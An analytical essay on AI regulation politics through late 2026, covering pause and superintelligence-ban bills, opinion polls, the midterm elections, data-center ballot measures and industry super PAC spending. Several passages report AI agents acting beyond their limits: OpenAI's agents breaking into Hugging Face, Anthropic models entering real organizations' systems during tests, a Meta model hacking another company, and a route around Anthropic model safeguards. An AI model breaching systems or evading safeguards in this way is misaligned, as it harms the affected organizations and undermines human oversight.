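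These bills would struggle to get enough votes. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects the Democrats to have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat supported a bill, it would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and up to 40 House Republicans to override a veto by Trump. The sponsors also cannot count on every Democrat, since Khanna and Sherman, who both take the danger seriously, have asked for much less than a ban.

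Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career-advice group 80,000 Hours and wants strong AI laws, thinks milder measures are more likely to pass. He sees likely majorities in both parties for tighter export controls on China, and less certain ones for whistleblower protection, incident reports and kill switches. He also suggests a law on the theft of model weights, since the Chinese government may already be stealing them from American companies. Congress could require the companies to fix their security before they train more powerful models. A Republican could vote for that as a measure against China, and it would still stop training at any company that failed to comply.

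## Opinion polls and the 2026 midterm elections

In polls, most Americans said they wanted AI to slow down in 2023, when senators dismissed a pause as impossible, and again in the fall of 2026, when members of Congress were introducing bills to pause it. These results fit poorly with Joseph Lehman's account of the Overton window, in which the public changes its mind first and politicians follow. The midterm elections of November 2026 gave the first good evidence of whether a politician could lose a seat over AI.

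### Polls on slowing down

In April 2023, within weeks of the pause letter, the research group Rethink Priorities and the polling company YouGov each asked Americans about a pause. In July, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, paid YouGov to ask voters whether AI should slow down or speed up.

Three news organizations ran polls in the second half of September 2026, after a resignation at Anthropic and Dario Amodei's call for slower development had made headlines. The polling company Ipsos questioned people online for Reuters, and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes the poll. The Associated Press and the University of Chicago run a research center, AP-NORC, which recruits its panel by random selection. Labow (2026) reports the center's results in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

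| Poll | People asked | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 adults | A pause on some kinds of AI research | 51% support, 25% oppose |
| YouGov, April 2023 | Adults, with several wordings | A six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | 58–61% support, 19–23% oppose |
| AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | 1,001 voters | Slow AI down or speed it up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
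| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | 1,277 adults | Whether slowing AI development would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 adults | How fast AI is developing in the US | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

CBS News and YouGov also interviewed 2,051 adults from September 16 to 18. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarized their view as wanting to slow AI development but not stop it.

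These polls don't form a trend, because no two used the same question. The difference between 72 percent in 2023 and 55 percent in 2026 therefore doesn't show that support for slowing down fell. In both years, only a small minority of respondents opposed slowing down.

### Questions that pollsters repeated

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned was 37 percent in 2021, 38 percent in 2022, 52 percent in 2023, 51 percent in 2024 and 50 percent in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came in the months after ChatGPT's release. The share stopped rising before California passed its first AI safety bill and well before anyone in Congress proposed a ban.

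In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in October 2026, 62 percent of voters feared that people will lose control of AI, about the same share as in August 2025. Between the two polls, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, an Anthropic researcher had resigned in protest, and the heads of the leading companies had said they were worried. Reuters and Ipsos have also asked since March 2026 whether AI is having a negative effect on society. In September, 39 percent said yes, the highest share so far, but the three-point rise from August was within the poll's margin of error.

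In the September poll, 69 percent said they had followed reports that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The warnings may have mostly reached people who already believed them. Fear may also have grown stronger among people who were already worried, which a count of worried people would not show.

### Slow, pause, stop and ban

Poll answers depend heavily on the verb in the question. "Slow down" is the easiest to accept because it doesn't specify by how much or who would lose out. The pause that pollsters asked about in 2023 was also mild, since it would cover only some kinds of AI and, in YouGov's version, end after six months. "Stop" suggests giving up something people already use, which is probably why Americans did not go that far in the CBS News poll.

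A ban on superintelligence has polled well when pollsters attached a condition to it. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey of 2,000 adults, 64 percent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The figure includes both people who would accept superintelligence under the right conditions and people who never would. It is good evidence of support for the institute's petition, which had a similar condition, but weaker evidence of support for the permanent ban that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced.

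Wording also matters when pollsters ask about China. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent said it was more important for the United States to develop AI "safely and responsibly" than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, while 23 percent chose staying ahead. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. These results are bad news for President Trump's main argument against slowing down. But few people will say they oppose safety, and neither question asked whether respondents would accept Chinese companies taking the lead.

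Campaign groups paid for two of the surveys with the largest majorities, the AI Policy Institute's in 2023 and the Future of Life Institute's in 2025. Independent pollsters found the same preference, so the sponsors didn't invent it. Sponsors mostly influence which questions are asked and which answers are publicized. The difference between 72 percent and 55 percent probably comes partly from the questions and partly from the people asked, since one poll covered voters and the other all adults. Gallup found an even larger majority in a 2025 survey for a sponsor with different interests, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to beat China in technology. In that survey, 80 percent of adults preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 percent preferred speed.

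### How much voters cared

Very few voters named AI when pollsters asked for the single most important issue. In an October 2026 New York Times/Siena poll, voters described in their own words the issue that mattered most to their vote. Fewer than 0.5 percent said AI or data centers, which tied the subject for 19th, while 22 percent said the economy (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Was this the AI election?*, 2026). From April to September, no more than 1 percent of Americans told Gallup that the advance of computers and technology was the country's most important problem (Gallup, *Most Important Problem*). In an October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3 percent picked AI. When Ipsos (2026) asked the same question in June, 19 percent chose the economy and jobs, and 13 percent chose threats to democracy. In late August, 47 percent of registered voters said the cost of living would be the single most important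 factor in their vote (Ipsos, *Cost of living remains top of mind for voters*, 2026).

Still, Hashim and colleagues point out that AI ranked above education in the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, and above crime, gun policy and racism in the Times/Siena poll of battleground states. Hardly anyone had based their vote on AI in 2024. They also think campaign spending is better evidence than polls, because candidates who misjudge what moves voters can lose. Technology and AI ranked sixth among the topics of Democratic advertising, just behind foreign policy and ahead of crime. One advertisement in Montana featured Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, warning that AI might cause human extinction, a risk that had drawn laughter when a reporter asked about it at the White House in March 2023.

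Republicans also changed their message. Weigel (2026) found in *The year tech started losing* that the backlash against data centers had turned candidates in both parties into AI skeptics by August. One super PAC that Trump supported (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts independently of candidates) attacked Democrats for their ties to data centers. Florida's Republican attorney general advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI.

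The evidence suggests that opinion moved mostly in 2023, while the importance voters gave the issue rose mostly in 2026, from almost nothing to a level that was still low. An issue that decides few votes can still matter to politicians. Brad Carson, who leads the pro-safety group Public First, compares politics to "stitching together intense voters", and Hashim and colleagues note that gun safety and abortion have never been among most voters' top five issues.

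### Which party voters trusted

Before the election, neither party had won the public's trust on AI. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51 percent of adults agreed with neither party's AI policies. In September, AP-NORC found that 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent the Republicans and 39 percent neither. Sixty-seven percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and 31 percent approved.

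The two parties' voters may also be moving apart. In Pew's 2025 survey, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Republicans had been more worried in earlier years. In September 2026, however, 76 percent of Democrats told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, compared with 54 percent of Republicans. The questions differ, so the size of the change is uncertain, but one would expect such a change after Trump spent two years promoting fast development. A Republican politician can still call for slower development without contradicting most of the party's voters.

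### The result and the exit poll

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). They also took six governorships from Republicans, bringing their total to 30.

In NBC's exit poll, 23 percent of voters called AI and data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. The combined 56 percent is more than a hundred times the share who had named AI as their top issue in October.

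The gap comes mostly from how the two polls asked the question. The Times/Siena poll allowed one answer and gave no list, while the exit poll named AI and asked voters to rate it, so one person could call six issues major factors. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more voters cited corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran than cited AI. The 56 percent is better read as the share of voters who were unhappy or concerned enough about AI to say that it mattered.

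Most voters also expected AI to do society more harm than good. The New Republic's *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (2026) puts the share at 57 percent, while NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) puts it at two-thirds. Seventy-six percent of voters would oppose a new data center in their community. Most Republicans opposed one too, but they mainly voted for Republican candidates, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). For those voters, the issue did not outweigh party loyalty.

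### The data center measures

Voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers and approved restrictions in 40. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of industrial projects, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Counts differ slightly between trackers. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, while Perry, Ohio, put conditions on companies seeking tax breaks, according to Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*. In Downe Township, New Jersey, 87 percent of voters answered no to a nonbinding question on whether they supported data centers.

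The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) argues that this record was less sweeping than it looks. Twenty-one of the successful measures were in Ohio, and some only required approval for new projects or changed the zoning rules. Residents also probably put the question on the ballot where opposition was already strong. But three-quarters of voters in the national exit poll gave the same answer, so the measures reflected more than local opinion.

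It is less clear that people were voting on AI. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65 percent opposed data centers in their communities, including 76 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans. When asked why, 28 percent of respondents mentioned harm to the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility bills. Only 13 percent expressed broad distrust of AI and its industry, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Someone could vote for a moratorium because of noisy generators without having an opinion about superintelligence.

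The effect on AI companies could still be large. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoria might affect about 45 percent of the planned growth in American data center capacity. Two days after the election, the Nasdaq fell 5.5 percent and Nvidia fell 9.3 percent, and NDTV (2026) attributed the losses to fears of tighter scrutiny and slower construction. One banker told NDTV that capacity already under construction would keep AI development on track through 2028. After that, towns and states that object to power bills and noise might slow AI more than any federal law has, even though no one voted for a legally slowed pace, which is step 5 on the scale of positions.

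### The record of the campaign groups

Two networks of super PACs, funded in large part by AI companies and their investors, spent heavily on AI policy. Leading the Future wants light federal rules and has raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First supports stricter rules. Its affiliate Public First Action has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

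| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Light federal rules | Stricter oversight |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 | 10 |

Leading the Future won 85 percent of its races and Public First won 59 percent, according to NDTV Profit, which explains that many of Leading the Future's winners were in safe seats and had little record on AI. Leading the Future's success rate therefore reflects how it picked candidates more than what voters thought of its cause. Both networks did most of their work in the primaries, where they spent $50.7 million. By late October, they had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarized in HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*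 (2026).

Leading the Future's clearest success came in June, when Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety law, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan. The network spent $8 million against him, but Public First spent $15 million supporting him, so he can't have lost simply because his opponents spent more. The win also hurt the network, as OpenAI employees protested and Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation.

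The network did badly in competitive races. It spent more than $4 million on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, a Republican who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. It also backed Republican House candidates who lost in North Carolina and Montana, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Its winning candidates did not always side with its donors. It spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then supported state AI rules that the donors opposed.

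Two candidates whom Public First helped had written well-known state AI laws. Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won a safely Democratic seat in San Francisco. Manny Rutinel, an architect of the Colorado discrimination law that Trump's lawyers attacked, won a swing seat. Rutinel's victory is the better evidence that candidates can safely support such laws, because either party could have won his district, though it was a very good year for Democrats.

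### Whether AI decided votes

The claim that AI won the election for Democrats is mostly a claim about data centers. Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers. Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute told Reuters that the election looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump. A survey analysis in Talking Points Memo offers some statistical support. Among people who opposed data centers, 48 percent planned to vote for a Democrat for the House and 25 percent for a Republican, and the link remained after adjustment for party, ideology and demographic background. But the causation could run in either direction. Democrats had been attacking data centers for about a year, so some of their supporters may have adopted the position from their candidates.

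Jeff Van Drew, a New Jersey Republican, supported an AI data center that a company is building in his district before backing away from the project. He won by 17 points in 2024 and lost by three in 2026, a swing of 20 points. Republicans won the national House vote by almost three points in 2024, and one of the most accurate polls of 2026 had Democrats ahead by 12 (Weekend Reading, *Midterms Debrief with G. Elliott Morris*, 2026), so the national swing was about 15 points. That would leave roughly five points for local causes, including the data center, which was enough to decide the race. The winner, Zack Mullock, did best in the county where the data center is, but he was unsure how much it had mattered and said the question voters asked him most was "Will you be a decent human being?"

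Greg Abbott's defeat by Gina Hinojosa in Texas is harder to interpret. As governor, he had wanted the state to be the "epicenter of AI development", then announced a halt to new data center permits, which Hinojosa called a pause "in name only". Voters may have punished him for his earlier support, or they may have voted on other issues, in which case changing his mind would have made no difference.

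People on both sides of the AI debate doubted that the issue had been decisive. Adam Kovacevich, whose group Chamber of Progress represents technology companies, called data centers and AI a "low salience" issue. He has an interest in saying so, but Hiscott and Hendrycks, who write for the Center for AI Safety and would benefit from the opposite conclusion, also thought it was unclear how much AI had affected the congressional results. Morris, the pollster behind that accurate national poll, emphasized the cost of living, immigration and Trump's conduct. In *Big Tech goes down with GOP*, McHugh, Sutton and colleagues report that the Republican consultant Evan Swarztrauber put the Iran war first, adding that his party's association with "runaway AI" was "certainly not helping". Hashim thought AI had decided votes only in some local races and ballot measures.

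Researchers could settle more of this by comparing places with a planned data center to similar places without one, and by checking whether the swing to Democrats was larger where candidates had campaigned on AI. Politicians will act before that research is done. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects that on AI, members of Congress will be "much more frightened" of voters than of the industry's money. Hashim now thinks Congress will probably pass a law early in 2027 requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, responded to the election by noting that any such law still needs 60 votes in the Senate.

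## What moved the positions: the cases compared

In most of the nine cases since 2019, someone moved to a different step on the scale of positions, though not always toward more regulation.

| Case | Dates | Before | After | Who moved | What came just before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance in the US and Britain | 2019 to March 2023 | Existing law | 2 | Trump's and Biden's White Houses, British ministers | City bans on facial recognition; Britain's AI strategy |
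| Licensing debate | March to October 2023 | 2 | 3 | Biden | ChatGPT, the pause letter, the extinction statement |
| State safety laws | February 2024 to July 2026 | No state law | 3 | Governors and legislators in California, New York and Illinois | Biden's order; later, the veto of SB 1047 |
| Federal turn against regulation | 2025 | 3 | 1 | Trump and Republican leaders in Congress | Trump's return to office |
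| EU AI Act | April 2021 to July 2026 | Existing law | 4, with some duties delayed | EU lawmakers | ChatGPT; later, pressure from companies and Washington |
| Shutdown of two Anthropic models | June 2026 | 2 | 4 in practice | Howard Lutnick | Amazon's report of a way around the safeguards |
| Companies' calls to slow down | July to December 2026 | 4 | 5 | Dario Amodei, with partial support from rivals | The Hugging Face break-in, Jacob Coxon's resignation |
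| Bills to pause AI and ban superintelligence | March to September 2026 | 4 | 6 and 7 | Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar | The superintelligence petition, the Hugging Face break-in |
| Polls and midterms | April 2023 to November 2026 | 5 | 5 | Candidates, more than voters | Data center construction, a summer of hacking incidents |

Timing alone proves little about what moved the positions, and the cases overlap because many of the same people appear in several of them. But an explanation is less convincing if positions moved without the supposed cause, or if the cause was present and positions didn't move.

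### Voters

Overton's colleagues expected the public to change its mind first and lawmakers to follow. Public concern about AI rose sharply around ChatGPT's release and then leveled off, so if they were right, governments would have tightened the rules after 2023 and kept them tight. Biden's reporting rule and the state safety laws fit this pattern, but the federal turn of 2025 does not, because Republican leaders moved to step 1 while half of Americans were still more concerned than excited about AI. Schneier wrote in *As the US Midterms Approach* that Trump's order against state AI laws challenged the will of voters from California to South Dakota.

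The Senate's behavior in 2023 also fits poorly. In *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing*, a senator tells expert witnesses that the word he kept hearing from people about AI was "scary". Congress still passed no AI regulation. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats polls and expert warnings as grounds for optimism about international cooperation, but concedes that growing concern does not necessarily change policy.

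Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that when an issue has low salience, officials and organized interests decide it. In their June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

Overton's view fits the cases better if voters lead only on the issues they care about. Ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli summary of a Politico investigation, reports that no Democratic campaign advertisement mentioned data centers between 2020 and 2024, while 659 did in the 2026 campaign. Voters cared mostly about data centers, jobs and children. These concerns help explain the local data center restrictions and the Senate's defense of state child safety laws, but not a bill to ban superintelligence.

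### Sudden events

The summer of 2026 is the best evidence that events move politicians. Days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, six House members from both parties proposed requiring security audits of the most powerful models (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*). The Commerce Department would accredit the auditors. In September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up the pending AI bills (ExecutiveGov, *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). That month Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, ordered California officials to speed up work on a law on independent oversight of AI companies, the Los Angeles Times reported.

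By then politicians had several incidents to cite. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders's office also pointed to three cases in which Anthropic's models had entered real organizations' systems during tests, and one in which a Meta model had hacked another company. This fits the finding that accumulated experience shifts positions more than a single shock does.

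Engagious, a company that runs focus groups, accidentally ran something close to a test of the Hugging Face break-in's effect. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions in which people turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. In late July the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the script told the story of the break-in instead, and it worked with both groups. Most participants had never heard of the break-in, and many were horrified.

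The groups were small, and Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds, so this evidence is only suggestive. Participants in the July round had supported specific rules, such as federal testing and an emergency shutdown switch, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. The break-in made the danger believable, but support for regulation hardly depended on it.

Several cases had no such event. The European Commission proposed the AI Act, and Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, without a disaster to cite. No AI incident explains Trump's repeal of Biden's order. Lutnick shut down the Anthropic models after a private warning from Amazon's chief executive, before the public had heard of any problem. Even when an event changes people's positions, it doesn't determine which policy they support. After the Hugging Face break-in, House members proposed audits, Sanders a ban, Amodei a slower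 pace set by law, and Trump a voluntary accord.

### Warnings from insiders

If insiders' warnings move politicians, the warnings that involve a personal or commercial sacrifice should move them most. Events in the fall of 2026 fit this reasonably well. Coxon gave up his shares, Amodei's company delayed its next model, and Andy Burnham read his own institute's letter to members of Parliament. But Republican leaders in Washington dismissed the executives' September warnings. The extinction statement of 2023, which the heads of the leading companies signed, also led to no federal statute.

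Executives also adjust their statements to suit the government in power. Zvi Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* quotes Peter Wildeford, who compared Altman's two appearances before senators. Altman proposed a licensing agency under Biden, but under Trump he said that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". One guess in the post is that he was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. If so, the change of government moved the insider's position, and this explanation requires the reverse.

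Researchers have also tested whether warnings about extinction persuade the public. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on the subject. The median estimate of the risk, if companies develop advanced AI unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent, and people who knew least about the topic changed most. Afterward, 96 percent agreed that the risk should be a global priority. But an audience with a median estimate of 50 percent before the talk is unusual, and the study had no comparison group.

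Hoes and Gilardi ran a stronger test in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), with three experiments on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Participants still thought the present harms were more likely.

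Critics of the pause letter feared that talk of extinction would distract people from harms already happening. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of this. In the second experiment, people who read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, which could easily be chance. The public can apparently worry about both extinction and present harms, but nobody has run the same experiment on legislators, who have less time.

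Getting people to act is harder than raising their concern. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, while those about extinction came last in every demographic group. They attribute extinction's low ranking to people's reluctance to think about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth and the lack of a link to their own lives. They wrote in 2025, before the Hugging Face break-in gave the danger a concrete example. But campaigners in 2026 seem to have reached the same conclusion, because Ynet attributes their success to translating the fear of extinction into worries about jobs, children and data centers. It would therefore be a mistake to read the midterms as a vote for a pause.

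### Extreme demands

Campaigners' radical demands could work by persuading people or by making milder proposals look reasonable. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg's experiments on the radical flank effect varied a group's agenda separately from its tactics. In the animal rights experiment, participants first read about a group that wanted either to improve conditions on factory farms or to end all human use of animals. The group either marched peacefully or blocked traffic, threw blood on meat trucks and sometimes advocated violence. All participants then read about the same moderate group. The researchers measured support for each group on a seven-point scale.

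| What the researchers varied in the first group | Support for the first group | Support for the moderate second group |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda, from moderate to radical | Fell from 4.46 to 2.53 | No reliable change |
| Tactics, from moderate to radical | Fell from 3.94 to 2.99 | Rose from 5.01 to 5.25 |

The moderates gained about 0.14 standard deviations, and the gain was about the same in the climate movement experiment. With an effect of this size, a random reader who had read about radical tactics would rate the moderates higher than a random reader from the other condition roughly 54 times in 100. The design may also exaggerate the effect, because people read about the two groups one right after the other, which invites comparison.

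A radical agenda also reduced support for the group that held it by twice as much as radical tactics did. Campaigners for a halt to AI may fare better, because most Americans already favor slowing AI down, whereas a demand to end all use of animals is far from what most people want. A pause may seem radical mainly to politicians, whom these experiments did not study.

Other research on protest is mixed. In earlier experiments by Willer, described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, conservatives became less supportive of the anti-abortion movement after reading about activists who blocked a clinic's entrance. Liberals reacted the same way to anti-Trump protesters who blocked traffic. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) found a benefit for moderates outside the laboratory, while the French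 experiment on climate protest found none. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) covers two more experiments, with 178 and 511 people, in which extreme protest reduced support for the group responsible. In the second experiment, extreme protest also made people more concerned about climate change and did not harm the wider movement.

The AI cases offer some evidence that persuasion moved positions. Members of Congress introduced a ban on superintelligence eleven months after the petition for one. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI asked lawmakers to sign a statement that named the risk of extinction and called for binding rules on the most powerful AI. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, recalls that the first staffers and members of Parliament to see it said nobody would sign a statement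 containing the word "extinction". More than 100 lawmakers had signed by February 2026. The first few were the hardest to win over, and the work became easier after 40 or 50 had signed and supporters began introducing García Martínez to colleagues. Party mattered less than whether lawmakers knew about computing or had worked on problems that require international cooperation, such as protecting the environment.

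By May 2026 the total was 125, according to lgonza in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Nearly half of the lawmakers who were not already supporters signed after a meeting, and about three staff members did the work. Eleven members of Parliament from three parties also sponsored an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. The post's two writers acknowledge that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI, but the signatures are public.

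This suggests that lawmakers' sense of what is safe to say depends heavily on what their colleagues have already said. It is weaker evidence about reelection, Joseph Lehman's test, because about half of the 93 signers in Westminster were in the House of Lords, whose members never face voters. Labour had also already promised the binding rules in the statement, so its members risked little by signing. The government remained at step 2. García Martínez herself gives some of the credit to visible harms such as sexualized deepfakes.

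Two cases count more directly against this explanation. British ministers were already considering compulsory reporting before the pause letter made news. In the United States, federal policy moved to step 1 after two years of calls for a pause.

### Companies and their money

If companies decide what is acceptable, laws should weaken wherever large developers object. This explanation fits the cuts that turned SB 1047 into SB 53, Kathy Hochul's rewriting of New York's bill, and France's change of mind after Mistral's rise. It also fits Ted Lieu's views at first. Lieu, a California Democrat, said in 2023 that advanced AI had him "freaked out". *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* describes a lobbying campaign led by IBM and Meta, after which Lieu, by then co-chair of the House's AI task force, was unconvinced that Congress had to crack down. But after the Hugging Face break-in,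 his office was publicizing the AI Kill Switch Act.

Companies also have far more access than their critics. lgonza counted 8.7 industry voices for each non-industry voice in meetings on AI at Britain's technology department from late 2024 through 2025. Ministers have good reasons to meet the companies they might regulate, so the imbalance doesn't prove undue influence.

The Senate's vote on the moratorium is the best evidence against this explanation. According to Ynet, the attempt to override state laws in May 2025 was a turning point because it provoked the coalition that fought the industry in 2026. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that AI super PACs changed tactics after a backlash from both parties. Alex Bores, whom the industry had spent heavily to defeat in his primary, said in November that allying with the worst parts of the industry was "kryptonite for a campaign",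 according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Democrats did very well that year, so he may be overstating how much AI mattered. But Illinois legislators approved outside audits almost unanimously, and Lutnick shut down models that Anthropic badly wanted to keep selling.

The companies also disagree with one another, and since 2026 some have paid for campaigns on the other side. The companies have been most successful at weakening particular provisions in negotiations that few voters follow. Their support can hurt the side they back when the public is watching.

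### Party control and China

Trump's return in January 2025 is the clearest case of a change of government moving policy, because federal policy changed within days. After that, party is a poor guide to positions on AI regulation. Republican senators helped defeat their own party's moratorium, a Republican administration shut down two AI models, and Trump endorsed outside audits. Two Democratic governors, Newsom and Hochul, did more than any Republican to weaken the state safety bills. Britain changed governing parties in 2024 but is still at step 2.

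Rivalry with China explains even less of the movement, because it was present throughout. Senators cited it to oppose a pause in 2023, and Trump cited it to oppose a slowdown in 2026, even after his own officials had halted two American models. Concern about China doesn't always lead people to oppose regulation. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a hearing of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, held while Congress was debating the moratorium. Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, said there that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released "until we know it's safe". Some of the conservative men in the Engagious sessions worried that nothing would hold China to the same rules, but most of those men favored a binding international agreement. Sanders made a similar case by citing Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, according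 to the Los Angeles Times.

None of the six explanations fits all nine cases. Party control best explains the federal turn in 2025, while incidents and insiders' warnings best explain why so many politicians moved in the second half of 2026. Lobbying accounts for much of the difference between what legislators first proposed and what governors signed. Voters had favored slower development since 2023, so their opinions can't explain the timing, but AI's growing importance to them made it riskier for politicians to side with the industry. Campaigners' influence is the hardest to measure, and they disagree among themselves about how to exert it.

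### The dispute over asking for a pause

Holly Elmore argues that campaigners make a pause thinkable by asking for one. Her example is gay marriage, which almost no older person she knew supported in 2000. People who change their minds on an issue like this soon forget they ever thought otherwise, she writes, so they underestimate how far opinion can move. Elmore expects that a pause "will very likely feel impossible until it feels inevitable". On this view, experts who tell campaigners to ask only for what is feasible help keep a pause infeasible.

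Her critics within the AI safety movement mostly think that asking for a pause uses up political capital, though they don't object to the pause itself. When a group that supports a pause asks for something modest, opponents can quote that support and accuse the group of wanting to throw away America's lead or, because of Eliezer Yudkowsky's article, to bomb data centers. A request for basic reporting is harder to attack and more likely to become law. Anton Leicht's fear of a partisan backlash supports their view. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* explains that the movement has historically preferred an "inside game", and describes an episode that shows one risk of leaving it. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat allegedly made by an activist from the group Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence, but opponents could still use such an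 episode against the whole movement. Simpson and colleagues also note that opponents may deliberately tie a movement's moderates to its radicals, which could cancel any benefit the moderates get from the contrast.

Lawmakers will discuss extinction and even a ban, so the advisers who said nobody would were wrong. Moderation has also done little to protect bills from attack. SB 1047 did not include a pause, but its opponents still said it would stifle innovation and drive engineers out of California. There is little sign so far that calls for a pause have lost votes for milder bills, since three states passed safety laws as those calls grew louder.

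The evidence doesn't show that those calls caused the movement Elmore describes. Gay marriage is a favorable comparison because that campaign won. The campaign to abolish the police also asked for something unthinkable, and Matthew Yglesias thinks it set back modest reform. ControlAI's success doesn't settle the question either, because the group warned of extinction but made a fairly ordinary request for binding regulation, and pressed for a prohibition only once lawmakers understood the issue.

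Both sides have so far relied mostly on analogies, and an experiment could provide better evidence. ControlAI had briefed staff in more than 90 congressional offices by May 2026, according to lgonza. A group working on that scale could randomly assign offices to hear a request for either a pause or reporting rules, then compare how many in each set agree to a second meeting or sponsor a bill.

### Where the cases differ

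A factor that explains much of the shift in one country can explain little in another. EU lawmakers reached step 4 without a disaster or a costly election campaign over AI, and the delay of 2026 left their rules for the most powerful models in place. Ynet contrasts this with the hundreds of millions of dollars in the American fight, and with China, where the Communist Party supervises algorithms closely but builds data centers regardless of residents' objections. British politicians have given some of the gravest official warnings but passed none of the binding rules that Labour promised. American politicians hold positions across almost the whole scale, from overriding state laws to banning superintelligence.

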